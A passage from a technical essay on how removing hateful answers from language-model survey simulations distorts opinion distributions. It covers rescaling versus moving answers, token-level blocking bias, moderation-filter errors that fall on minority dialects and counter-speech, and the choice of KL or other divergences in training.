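
Dropping only the offending answer leaves support for tariffs at 46%, but a researcher could no longer discover that this support is correlated with the excluded view. In the full data, 30% of people who favour tariffs hold that view, compared with 11% of those who don't. After removal, both figures are zero.

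The distortion is worse if a simulator then gives these people a permitted answer at random. A fifth of the people recorded as accepting such marriages would actually hold the excluded view. If 70% of people with that view favour tariffs, compared with 40% of the people who gave each permitted answer, measured support among those recorded as accepting the marriages would be 46%. Leaving the answer blank and marking it as withheld avoids this, since the data would still show 70% support among people with a withheld answer.

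Survey researchers have found that much milder changes can disturb the links between answers. *Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) reviews experiments in which pollsters first asked some respondents whether they had an opinion. This raised the share of "don't know" answers by 20 to 25 percentage points. Among people who did give an opinion, the share holding each view mostly stayed the same, as did the relations between opinions and traits such as education. But the associations between opinions sometimes changed significantly, becoming stronger in one case and weaker in another. A model could therefore match the distribution of answers to each question and still get the links between questions wrong.

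Publishing the excluded share does little to help readers recover the original opinion shares or the links between answers to different questions. Suppose a filter drops 20% of respondents and support for tariffs falls from 46% to 40%. To recover the original figure, a reader also needs to know that 70% of the dropped respondents favoured tariffs, and needs a similar figure for every other question. If the developer drops only individual answers rather than whole respondents, the reader can restore the shares for each question, but restoring the link between two questions takes a table showing how people answered both.

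Models trained on SubPOP largely escape this problem because its targets are separate answer shares for each question. Editing the targets for a marriage question does not change the targets for a tariff question. The data also do not record how any one person answered two questions, so there is less information to lose.

### Where the missing people would go

Rescaled shares describe only the people who did not choose answer E. Using them to predict what everyone would say without that option assumes that the people who chose E would split among the other answers in the same proportions as everyone else. In the five-answer marriage example, this would mean that a third of the people who want a ban would otherwise welcome such marriages, another 28% would accept them, and only 17% would feel uneasy, which is hard to believe.

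The assumption behind such a forecast is Luce's choice axiom, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. As *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (2026) explains, the axiom holds that adding or withdrawing other options leaves the ratio between any two options' probabilities unchanged. For any two lists of options $S$ and $T$ that both contain $a$ and $b$,

$$\frac{P(a \mid S)}{P(b \mid S)} = \frac{P(a \mid T)}{P(b \mid T)}$$

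Economists usually call this property the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Language models have it because their last step, the softmax, turns a score $s_i$ for each option into a probability proportional to $e^{s_i}$. The ratio of two probabilities is then $e^{s_a - s_b}$, which doesn't depend on any other option. When a developer blocks the letter E, the probabilities of the other letters therefore all rise by the same factor.

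The classic objection dates from 1960. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the economist Gerard Debreu, whose example involved two recordings of one piece of music. Later writers used buses instead, and Bierlaire gives the arithmetic in *Nested logit models*. Half of a town's commuters drive and half take the bus. If some of the buses are red and some are blue, and the model treats the colours as separate options, it gives each of the three options a third. The predicted share of drivers falls from a half to a third because of the colour of the buses. Presumably, half of real commuters would still drive and a quarter would take each colour of bus.

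Removing an answer reverses the example. If the company withdraws the red buses, rescaling predicts that two-thirds of commuters will drive, although the obvious choice for a red-bus passenger is a blue bus. Wanting a ban and feeling uneasy aren't as alike as the two buses, but they are much closer to each other than either is to welcoming the marriage.

Economists often deal with this by putting similar options in a "nest". In a nested logit model, a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 describes how different the options in a nest are, and lower values mean more alike. In the marriage example, 25% of people choose D ("uneasy") or E, and 60% of those choose D. If D and E form a nest, then withdrawing E gives D a share of

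$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.6^{\lambda}}{0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.6^{\lambda}}$$

With $\lambda = 1$ this is 16.7%, the same as rescaling. With $\lambda = 0.5$ it is 20.5%, and as $\lambda$ approaches zero it approaches 25%, where everyone who wanted a ban now says "uneasy". Rescaling is therefore one end of a range, and finding where a real population falls within it requires data.

Bakshi and colleagues looked for this kind of effect in 1.8 million votes by people choosing between chatbots. Comparisons between closely related models were more lopsided than a single score per model would predict. They also had language models pick the best of three answers. A near-copy took its votes mostly from the answer it resembled, but the effect was small, changing the odds by about 10%, and it was smaller still within a single prompt. Part of it probably came from pooling prompts on which different models did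 well. Pooling people has the same effect, so even if the axiom held within groups X and Y, it would fail slightly for the two together. Rescaling each group separately gives an average acceptance of 87.6%, while pooling them first gives 87.9%.

### What happens when pollsters change the options

The axiom predicts answers well when the extra option is "don't know". In 1974 and 1982, the General Social Survey asked whether the local courts dealt too harshly or not harshly enough with criminals, and offered a random half of respondents the option of saying they didn't have enough information. Schuman and Scott (1988), in *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments*, report that this option raised the share of "don't know" answers from 7% to 29% in 1974 and from 4% to 14% in 1982. Among those who did answer, the share who said "not harshly enough" barely changed. It was 84% without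 the extra option and 85% with it in 1974, and 90% without it and 89% with it in 1982.

Results are mixed on whether offering a neutral middle option changes the balance of the other answers. Presser and Schuman found in 1980 that the option drew people from both sides in proportion, and a later replication by mail had the same result. But Kalton and Schuman note that this did not hold in two of three experiments by Kalton and others, and *Middle alternatives revisited* cites a 1987 study by Bishop in which the balance also changed.

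The axiom fails most clearly on a question about what people most want from a job. Some respondents answered in their own words and others chose from a card with five options. Nearly 60% of the free answers, such as pleasant work or good conditions, did not fit any option on the card. Giving people the card is therefore like removing 60% of the answers. If the axiom held, each of the five options would have become about two and a half times as common. Instead, according to Kalton and Schuman, high pay and job security had almost the same shares either way. A feeling of accomplishment rose from 21% to 59% with the card, and chances for advancement from 2% to 17%. People who would have said "pleasant work" apparently chose the closest option on the card. Seeing an option in print may also have made it more appealing, so the missing answers may not explain the whole difference.

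An experiment on evolution shows how much the effect can vary between groups. In 2018, Pew Research Center (2019) asked half of a sample whether humans had evolved or had always existed in their present form, and then asked only those who said "evolved" whether God had guided the process. The other half saw all three views at once. In the first half, 31% said that humans had always existed in their present form, compared with 18% in the second. Some religious people had evidently picked the creationist answer because they couldn't yet see one that mentioned God.

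When Pew Research Center asked about human evolution in two questions, 66% of white evangelical Protestants gave the creationist answer, but when it asked in one question, 62% accepted evolution. Among Black Protestants, the creationist share was 59% with two questions and 27% with one. The format hardly affected people without a religion, of whom 87% accepted evolution with two questions and 88% with one. The gap between them and white evangelical Protestants was therefore 26 points with one question and at least 53 with two.

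The single question has since become Pew's standard wording. NCSE's *Vast majority of Americans accept human evolution, new survey finds* reports that in 2023–24, 33% of Americans said humans had evolved without God's involvement, 47% said God had guided evolution and 17% gave the creationist answer. If a developer removed the view that God guided evolution and rescaled the other two, the forecast would show 66% believing that God had no role. It would wrongly assign that belief to about two-thirds of the people who think God guided evolution.

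The answer options can also change how much prejudice a survey finds. In the 1974 General Social Survey, 47% of people agreed that most men are better suited emotionally for politics than most women. When the question instead offered a choice between men, women and "equally suited", only 33% chose men. In 1982 the figures were 38% and 24%, and the gap between people who had not finished high school and people with some college education was 30 points in the first version and 13 in the second. Some of the difference between versions reflects a general tendency to agree with statements. In another experiment that Kalton and Schuman describe, 60% agreed that individuals are more to blame for crime than social conditions, but only 43% disagreed with the opposite statement.

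None of these experiments removed a hateful answer, so they are only indirect evidence. They suggest that when the removed option is neutral and unrelated to the others, the people who would have chosen it spread across the remaining answers in proportion to those answers' popularity. When there is a neighbouring answer, they move to that instead. Hateful answers are usually at the end of a scale, next to a milder version of the same attitude, so rescaling the remaining answers is likely to predict people's choices poorly.

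Comparing two random halves of a sample also can't show which individuals moved. It would be better to ask everyone who chose E which of the other four answers they would pick if they had to. With that one extra question, a developer could use people's real second choices. Publishing the excluded share lets a reader restore the original distribution but doesn't show second choices.

When an option is removed from the question itself, language models don't reliably follow the axiom either. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives the example of a World Values Survey question on the importance of family. With all the options present, a model might give "very important" 84% and "not very important" 7%. Without "not at all important", which had very little probability, the figures might be 75% and 15%. Rescaling would have raised both shares slightly. Deleting E from the prompt can change the scores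 of all the other answers, so a developer who wants the rescaled distribution should leave E in the prompt and block its letter in the output.

### Blocking words is different from removing answers

Blocking a letter works for multiple choice because the answer is a single token, the word or piece of a word that a model writes in one step. A free-text reply takes many steps. The usual way to enforce a rule on it is to block, at each step, every token that would make a permitted reply impossible, and rescale the probabilities of the rest. Even when this blocks exactly the right replies, it changes the permitted replies' shares relative to one another.

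*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes three digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. If only sequences with exactly one 1 are permitted, 001, 010 and 100 remain. The model is equally likely to write each of these, so each should have a probability of one third after the others are removed.

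With token-by-token blocking, the model starts with 0 half the time and with 1 half the time, because either can lead to a permitted sequence. If it starts with 1, the other two digits have to be 0, so 100 gets half the probability. If it starts with 0, it can continue to 001 or 010, which get a quarter each. This method can't adjust for the fact that twice as many permitted sequences start with 0 as with 1.

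The consequences can be much worse than this. *AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model completing a line of code that should compute the rank of a matrix. The model gave a probability of 57% to a function that no longer existed, 19% to the correct replacement, and 0.2% to an unrelated function whose name began with the same word as the obsolete one, "matrix". Blocking the obsolete function raised the unrelated one to 58%, because the model wrote "matrix" before it reached the forbidden part of the name.

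Opinions could be distorted in the same way. Suppose a model begins 10.5% of its replies on marriage with "They should be" and continues with "banned" in 10% of all replies and "celebrated" in 0.5%. If the word "banned" is blocked, all of these replies continue with "celebrated", whose share rises from 0.5% to 10.5%. Removing the whole answers that say "banned" and rescaling the rest would raise that share to less than 0.6%.

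Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, give a formula for the error. Let $\alpha_t$ be the total probability of the permitted tokens at step $t$. If the model's own probability of writing a permitted reply $z$ is $p(z)$, blocking changes it to

$$q(z) = \frac{p(z)}{\alpha_1 \alpha_2 \cdots \alpha_T}$$

| Sequence | Model's own probability | Product of the $\alpha_t$ | With blocking | Correct share |
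|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 010 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 100 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Rescaling divides every permitted reply's share by the same number, so a reader who knows the excluded share can undo it. Blocking uses a divisor that varies between replies, so knowing the excluded share is not enough to recover the true shares. In this example the excluded share is 5/8, and multiplying the shares under blocking by the remaining 3/8 gives 3/32, 3/32 and 3/16, but the true shares are all 1/8. A developer could instead record the product of the $\alpha_t$ for each reply and use it as a weight. Multiplying 1/4 by 1/2, and 1/2 by 1/4, gives the correct 1/8, and the average of the recorded products is 3/8, the permitted share. This corrects a table of results, but it doesn't help a user who has already received the wrong reply.

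Several methods try to correct the shares as the model writes. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives the ideal correction, which multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the model would finish a permitted reply after writing that token. In the three-digit example, that chance is 1/2 after a 0 and 1/4 after a 1. The model should therefore start with 0 two-thirds of the time, which makes the three sequences equally likely.

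Nobody can calculate this chance exactly for ordinary text, so Özgü and colleagues trained a small model to estimate it for programming languages, using 1,000 sample outputs for each grammar. Averaged over 14 grammars, the KL divergence from the correct distribution was four to five times lower than with blocking alone, and generation took at most 1.25 times as long. Results for database queries were less consistent, and blocking alone remained the best method for one of the four they tested.

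Dang and colleagues also estimate the chance of a permitted ending, but they have the model write several drafts in parallel and repeatedly replace the less promising ones with copies of the others. As the number of drafts grows, the output approaches the correct distribution. The more accurate version took three to ten times as long per token. AdapTrack lets the model go back and change an earlier word when most of the likely continuations are forbidden. In the matrix example, it would keep the word "matrix" less than 1% of the time. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) starts from a permitted output and revises it repeatedly, and its distribution also approaches the correct one with more revisions.

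Reddy and colleagues have the model write an unrestricted draft and then produce the final version with the draft in view. This raised a small model's score on school maths problems from 15% to 39% when the answers had to follow a strict format. The method is less suitable for opinions because it is designed to produce correct answers. If the draft calls for a ban, the model still has to replace that view in the final version, and nothing ensures that it will answer "welcome" or "uneasy" in the right proportions.

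Researchers have mostly tested these corrections on code and other strict formats, where a program can check at every step whether a valid ending is still possible. No such program exists for prejudice, since "They should be" can begin almost any opinion. Rejecting whole replies and drawing again gives the remaining opinions their exact shares, and Dang and colleagues use this method as their standard of comparison. They call it impractical for complex formats because the model might almost never produce a valid reply by chance, but short opinions need few extra attempts when only a small share is excluded.

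Redrawing takes more computation as texts get longer. If a simulated interview has 20 answers and each has a 10% chance of being excluded, only 12% of interviews pass, and the model has to generate about eight for each one kept. Redrawing only the excluded answers would take less computation, but later answers may depend on earlier ones, so the finished interviews would again have the wrong shares of each opinion. The more elaborate corrections could be worth adapting for long texts like these.

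## Whether filters remove only what they are meant to remove

Rejecting hateful replies and drawing again gives exact shares only if the classifier makes no mistakes. Real classifiers and the human raters they learn from both make mistakes. A filter can miss hateful text (a false negative) or remove harmless text (a false positive).

### When harmful text is rare

Let $h$ be the excluded share, as before, $s$ the fraction of harmful replies that the filter catches, and $f$ its false-positive rate, the fraction of harmless replies that it wrongly removes. The harmless share of everything it removes is

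$$\frac{f(1-h)}{f(1-h)+sh}$$

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) gives realistic error rates for a current guard, a model that screens text for safety. On an English benchmark, the guard's smaller version wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless texts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. Its developers checked the errors and found that most of the misses were mislabelled test items, but 97% of the false alarms were real mistakes. The table applies the original rates to a million replies.

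| Harmful share of replies | Harmful replies removed | Harmless replies removed | Harmless share of what is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 905 | 42,957 | 98% |
| 1% | 9,050 | 42,570 | 82% |
| 10% | 90,500 | 38,700 | 30% |
| 60% | 543,000 | 17,200 | 3% |

The filter works tolerably well on a direct question about marriage, where 10% give answer E, but most of the text it would remove from ordinary conversation would be harmless.

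These errors also spoil the use of the rejected fraction as an estimate of the excluded share. When 1% of replies are harmful, this filter rejects 5.2% of them. A developer who knows the error rates can correct the rejected fraction $r$:

$$\hat{h} = \frac{r-f}{s-f}$$

This gives the correct figure, 1%. But if the developer believes that $f$ is 3.5% when it is 4.3%, the estimate is 1.9%, almost double the true figure. The developer therefore needs error rates for the particular question and, because they differ between groups of people, for each group.

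### Whose writing the filters remove

The best-known early evidence comes from C4, a collection of 365 million web documents for training language models. Its makers deleted every document that contained a word from a list of "bad" words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version that skipped this step, using a statistical model to guess each document's dialect. The filter removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. At those rates, if African American English had made up 5% of the documents before filtering, it would have made up about 3% afterward.

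The dialect model was trained on tweets and may have misjudged some web pages, but the list was crude. In a sample of 100,000 removed documents, only 31% were in largely sexual clusters. Others were about medicine, law or politics. Of the identity terms Dodge and colleagues checked, those for sexual orientations were the most likely to get a document removed.

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters on web pages from 2024 and counted how many mentions of known people each one removed. C4's word list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. Three toxicity classifiers removed less than 1% for every group, but two of them still removed mentions of women two to four times as often as mentions of men. Some of these removals were intended, since the Western women whose mentions were removed most often were pornographic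 actors. The study didn't test dialects. Outsiders can't easily run the same test on the filters used for current models, because most developers no longer publish them.

A classifier's errors can also carry over into a model that developers train or steer with it. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2 and measured its perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. With one method, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned identities such as "gay" or "Muslim". Another method has an adjustable strength. GPT-2's perplexity on African American English was about three times as high as on White-aligned English without the method, and almost 400 times as high at a strong setting. Human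 judges also found that the detoxified models' text went off topic more when the prompt was in African American English.

Xu and colleagues blamed the training labels. Raters unfamiliar with the dialect had marked harmless text as toxic. And because people who attack minority groups usually name them, the groups' names had come to predict toxicity.

GPT-2 is obsolete, but *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) found that the second problem was still common in the five commercial moderation services it audited. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. Replacing a majority group's name with a minority group's in a sentence usually raised the score, most consistently for LGBTQ people.

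The newest models do better. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four current Chinese models in September 2026 on HateCheck, a set of short test sentences about seven groups. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. On sentences identical except for the group's name, however, the gap was only 3.6 percentage points. Eight of the 13 false alarms about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, words that members of the insulted group use among themselves with pride or affection. Naming a minority is apparently no longer the main trigger for these models. Smaller models can still flag harmless sentences about minorities. In an example from *Safety-Flag* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both flagged a sentence about how hard, and how freeing, it was to come out to one's parents.

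Reclaimed slurs remain very difficult. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, compared eight systems with the majority judgement of raters from the targeted communities on 300 social media posts. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Across all three slurs, it ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, and it was lowest for the slur against Black people. One guard, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use. (It was built to screen requests to chatbots, so this was not its usual job.)

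But the raters hardly agreed with one another. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), which describes how these judgements were collected, reports agreement within each community of between 0.06 and 0.21 on a similar scale. Some apparent filter errors are therefore cases with no settled answer, even among raters from the targeted group.

### Quoting hate and expressing it

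Someone who argues against a hateful statement often has to repeat it. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) asked several systems to identify hate speech among hateful statements and rebuttals written by experts. GPT-4 flagged 8.9% of the rebuttals as hate speech, and Perspective, a widely used Google scoring service that is now being withdrawn, flagged 20%. GPT-4 made these mistakes over three times as often on texts where, in a separate test, it had failed to recognise that the writer was only mentioning the offensive words.

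A longer prompt prevented most of these errors. It included an explanation of the difference between using and mentioning words, examples, and an instruction for GPT-4 to reason step by step. The share of rebuttals flagged fell to 1.6%, while the share of hateful statements caught fell only from 80.0% to 77.6%.

Some current systems still flag text that mentions hate or other sensitive subjects without endorsing harm. MiniMax M3.1 Flash, one of the models in Wang and Song's test, flagged 27 of 173 sentences that quoted hate in order to challenge it. Its explanations identified the quotations but still gave the quoted words as the reason for flagging. *GLiGuard* (2026) acknowledges that the guard model it presents sometimes treats mentioning a sensitive subject as endorsing harm. Such a filter would be a serious problem for a chatbot that reports opinions without voicing them, because it might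 block sentences such as "10% of adults said they would ban such marriages".

### Whose judgements the filters learn

Raters' prejudices can affect their labels. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Sap and colleagues found in 2022 that raters with more racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic. In an earlier experiment, telling raters which dialect a tweet was probably in made them less likely to label it offensive.

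In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated an uncensored model's replies to prompts about gender. Men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did. Toxicity ratings did not differ significantly by politics or race, but ratings of emotional awareness did. Conservatives rated the replies over a quarter more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did.

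People who rated the same reply disagreed about 85% of the time, so Ali and colleagues tried several ways of handling disagreement when they trained seven models to be less toxic. An automatic toxicity score fell by 0.242 when they used every rating, 0.229 when they averaged the ratings for each reply, 0.158 when they took the majority view, and 0.039 when they kept only unanimous ratings. Keeping only unanimous ratings probably did so poorly because it left few examples. Averaging did nearly as well as using every rating, even though it leaves only one label per reply, so the gain seems to come from counting the dissenters, not just from having more data.

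This experiment trained chat models, but a filter could use the same information. If a filter were trained to predict what share of raters object to a text, a developer could decide openly whether to remove a reply that 40% of them find hateful. A majority vote hides that choice by labeling the reply as not hateful.

### What goes missing from the matched opinions

People who have received slurs and threats are among those most likely to repeat them without endorsing them. Suppose the minority in the marriage example makes up 10% of the population and 90% of its members welcome such marriages, so that it supplies 30% of all welcoming replies. Now suppose a filter removes every E reply, but also 30% of the minority's replies, because many describe abuse, and 4% of everyone else's harmless replies. Welcoming replies then make up 31.6% of what is left, close to the 33.3% that a perfect filter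 would leave, but the minority supplies only 24% of them. A check of the overall shares would not show how much of the minority's testimony the filter had removed.

A filter that deletes counter-speech removes opponents of the hateful view along with its supporters. For example, deleting "My father wants these marriages banned, and he's wrong" removes an argument against answer E.

Filters can also mistake blunt language for hate speech. Of the 26 sentences that all four models got wrong in Wang and Song's study, 24 were abuse of individuals or of groups without legal protection, such as "You are human garbage." The models labelled these as hate speech, but HateCheck's definition excludes them. The five services in Hartmann and colleagues' audit missed between 33% and 75% of the toxic texts in ToxiGen, a collection of mostly implicit hate. A filter with both faults would remove rudeness more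 reliably than it removes answer E. It would delete a post by a man who swears about his daughter's wedding but would never stop her from marrying, and keep a polite proposal to outlaw the marriage.

The line between a harsh political view and hate is also unclear. Tencent's Hy4 Preview treated the claim that more immigrants in government "will ruin our country" as legitimate comment on immigration policy, while HateCheck labels it hateful. Many people would agree with the model's answer, and their share would vary by country.

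Hateful statements that a filter misses can also distort the remaining opinions. Hy4 missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups. It classed "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but recognised the version about trans people as hate. After such filtering, a population would look more hostile to women, relative to other groups, than it is.

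### Thresholds, appeals and labelled survey options

Some false positives are disputes about labels. When Hartmann and colleagues reread a sample of false positives, they judged 2% to 13%, depending on the service, to be hateful after all, so most were still errors.

A developer can also raise the threshold, so that the filter removes only what it scores as very likely to be hateful, but a filter this cautious can miss most toxic text. On ToxiGen, Perspective flagged only 1.2% of the harmless texts but missed 75.4% of the toxic ones. At those rates, answer E would fall only from 10% to 7.8% of replies, and 30% of what the filter removed would still be harmless, the same proportion as with HaloGuard. Raising the threshold also does little about confident mistakes. MiniMax's reported confidence was at least 0.9 for 84% of its errors.

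Better instructions help with some errors more than others. They worked well for quotation, where the evidence is usually in the text, but they help less when the meaning depends on who is speaking. When Chance and Chang told the guard model ShieldGemma that reclaimed language was allowed, its scores fell for both reclaimed and derogatory uses, so it flagged fewer harmless posts but risked missing more hateful ones. Wang and Song gave their models a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic, but this did not significantly narrow the gap for women. Because the definition doesn't mention immigration status, Hy4 began to miss more hostility towards immigrants.

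Appeals can reveal mistaken removals on social media, where people know their posts were deleted and can complain. A chatbot's discarded reply has no human author to appeal, and people whose web pages a filter drops from the training data never find out. A developer could instead have people check a random sample of what the filter removes. About 400 replies would be enough to estimate the harmless share to within five percentage points. The developer would need a sample of that size from each group to find out whether the errors affect one group more than others, and the checkers would still disagree about the hardest cases.

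For multiple-choice surveys, marking the harmful answer options by hand avoids most of these problems, because respondents pick a letter instead of writing text in which a filter could misread dialect or a quoted slur. Mistakes are still possible, but anyone can find and correct them by reading the list of marked options. However, the marks ignore people's reasons. Some people who want to ban intermarriage may belong to the minority and fear that it will end their community, but their answers are removed with the rest. The method also doesn't work for interviews or conversations, which have no answer options to mark.

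## How the choice of loss function decides where the probability goes

Marking the harmful options by hand settles which answers a model should not give. The developer still has to choose a loss function, the quantity that training minimizes. That choice affects where the probability removed from the harmful answers goes, and how much of it the trained model gives back to them.

### Rescaling the rest or moving E to its neighbour

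In the marriage example, a developer can remove answer E ("should be banned") by rescaling the other four answers or by moving its ten points to D ("uneasy"), the nearest answer. Common measures differ on which result is closer to the original survey.

| Measure | Rescaled | Moved to "uneasy" | Closest distribution without E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.100 | 0.100 | any that lowers no other answer |
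| $KL(Q\|P)$, in nats | 0.105 | 0.128 | rescaled |
| Sum of squared differences | 0.0127 | 0.0200 | 2.5 points added to each answer |
| Wasserstein, in steps | 0.278 | 0.100 | moved to "uneasy" |

Rescaling leaves out the people who chose E, while moving their answers to "uneasy" assumes that they all would otherwise have said that. On a scale from 0 for "should be banned" to 1 for "welcome", moving raises the average answer only from 0.625 to 0.650, compared with 0.694 after rescaling. Rescaling therefore makes the country look friendlier to the minority, which is a disadvantage in a simulator that has to estimate average hostility. But moving E raises unease from 15% to 25%, and nobody knows whether that increase is right. Rescaling and moving are the two extremes of the nested logit model, and people's real second choices probably lie between them.

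*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), like the work of Santurkar and colleagues, favours Wasserstein distance for questions with a scale. That suits the marriage question, but not a question such as which of several groups is most to blame for crime. The options there have no order, so an excluded answer has no nearest neighbour, and rescaling is the natural default.

The choice of measure matters less for some other purposes. Liu and colleagues refitted their mixture of stated and actual answers using Wasserstein distance instead of total variation, and the mixture was still the best method on average for all six models. However, they were comparing ways to express a full distribution and had not removed any answers.

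### What leakage costs

Even a perfect target doesn't fully determine what the trained model does, because training never matches the target exactly. Go and colleagues point out that the usual divergences all reach their minimum at the target, so the choice between them wouldn't matter for a model that could match it exactly. For a model that can't, different divergences may lead to quite different distributions.

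They write the divergences in one general form. With $R$ for the edited target and $Q$ for the model,

$$D_f(Q\|R) = \sum_{R(y)>0} R(y)\, f\!\left(\frac{Q(y)}{R(y)}\right) + c \cdot Q(\text{excluded set})$$

The convex function $f$ defines the divergence, and $c$ is the direct penalty on probability that the model gives to answers whose target is zero. Forward KL is $KL(R\|Q)$ and reverse KL is $KL(Q\|R)$. The table lists the values of $c$ that Go and colleagues give, then the total divergence when a model gives 2% or 10% of its probability to E and keeps the probabilities of the other answers in the right ratios.

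| | Direct penalty $c$ | Total cost of leaking 2% | Total cost of leaking 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0 | 0.020 | 0.105 |
| Total variation | 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.100 |
| Jensen–Shannon | log 2 (0.69) | 0.014 | 0.072 |
| Reverse KL | infinite | infinite | infinite |

Forward KL still penalizes leakage when $c$ is zero, because any probability that goes to E is missing from the permitted answers, and the first part of the formula penalizes that. The zero is also partly a convention. Go and colleagues show in an appendix that adding a multiple of $t-1$ to $f(t)$ changes $c$ but not the divergence. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) uses a different $f$ for forward KL and lists $c$ as 1. The total penalty doesn't depend on this convention. By that measure, only reverse KL rules out leakage, and Jensen–Shannon penalizes it the least of the four despite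 its larger constant.

Training depends on how heavily the loss penalizes leakage compared with other mistakes. Under forward KL, the penalty for leaking 10% to E is 0.105 nats, but the penalty for never saying "uneasy" is infinite. Under reverse KL, the penalty for any leakage is infinite, while the penalty is only 0.182 nats for never saying "uneasy" and 0.020 for dropping an acceptable view held by 2% of people. When a model can't both cover every permitted opinion and avoid the excluded answer, forward KL favors coverage with some leakage, while reverse KL favors avoiding the excluded answer, even if the model loses rare opinions that nobody objects to.

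Kruszewski and colleagues illustrate this with two permitted answers that should each get half the probability and a third that should get none. One model gives the permitted answers 33% each and the forbidden one 34%. Another gives the permitted answers 80% and 10%, and the forbidden one 10%. Forward KL is lower for the first model (0.42 against 0.57), although that model gives the forbidden answer more than three times as often.

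Forward KL separates neatly into leakage and everything else. Let $a$ be the total probability that the model gives to permitted answers, and let $Q_A$ be the model's distribution after rescaling those answers to 100%. Since $Q(y) = a\,Q_A(y)$ for each of them,

$$KL(R\|Q) = -\ln a + KL(R\|Q_A)$$

The first term measures leakage and the second measures errors in the ratios of the permitted answers. Leaking 2% to E adds about as much to the loss as outputting "uneasy" 10% of the time instead of 16.7%, so a model can offset one fault by reducing the other. But if the developer also rejects every E answer at output, only the second term remains. Training with forward KL and then blocking the excluded answers therefore seems better than relying on the loss both to prevent leakage and to keep the ratios accurate.

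Reverse KL also fails in practice when the target contains an exact zero. A softmax model gives every option some probability, so the loss is infinite for every model and training can't reduce it. The developer has to give E a tiny target instead. With a target of 0.01%, a model that puts 2% on E has a reverse KL of 0.086 nats, about four times its forward KL.

SubPOP's loss is forward KL, but the loss printed in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (Huang, Li and Shao, 2025) is reverse KL. Huang, Li and Shao trained models on small samples from five surveys, split by respondents' backgrounds. In a subgroup of ten people, there is a 35% chance that nobody gives an answer that 10% of the population would give. Reverse KL would then be infinite if the model gave that answer any probability, so their code presumably replaces zeros with a very small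 number. Their full method, which also learns how opinions shift between backgrounds, still worked well. With a small Qwen3 model, the average Wasserstein distance from the full surveys was 0.106, compared with 0.135 for the training samples. But they didn't compare the two directions of KL, so these results don't show which is better.

### Experiments on GPT-2 and on mathematical proofs

Go and colleagues tested the four divergences in 2023, mostly on the smallest version of GPT-2, by adapting Khalifa and colleagues' training method to each one. When the target favoured positive sentiment, reverse KL produced the most positive texts but also the least varied. When every text had to contain a rare word such as "amusing", they couldn't use reverse KL on the target that gave exactly zero probability to texts without the word. Forward KL did worse there than the alternatives, even when measured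 by forward KL.

They suspected that noise was the cause. Forward KL gives a very large weight to a text that the model writes much too rarely, so a few chance samples can dominate the training. Jensen–Shannon gave steadier updates and usually the best balance between meeting the constraint and keeping variety. The differences persisted in a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

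This weakness of forward KL applies to interviews and other free text, but mostly not to multiple-choice surveys. For a survey question, a training program can calculate the loss exactly from the model's probabilities for all five answer letters, without sampling any text.

Kruszewski and colleagues ran a more modern test, using a 7-billion-parameter model that writes mathematical proofs for Lean, a program that checks them. Their target distribution removes all the incorrect proofs and keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the correct ones. A developer might rescale a distribution of opinions in the same way. They trained the model with a family of divergences that runs from forward KL, at $\alpha = 0$, to reverse KL, at $\alpha = 1$. The table shows the results on 200 new problems, with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, for comparison.

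| | Attempts that were correct | Problems solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| Forward KL ($\alpha = 0$) | 61.8% | 88.0% |
| $\alpha = 0.5$ | 62.8% | 86.5% |
| $\alpha = 0.9$ | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| Near reverse KL ($\alpha = 0.999$) | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| GRPO | 70.0% | 81.0% |

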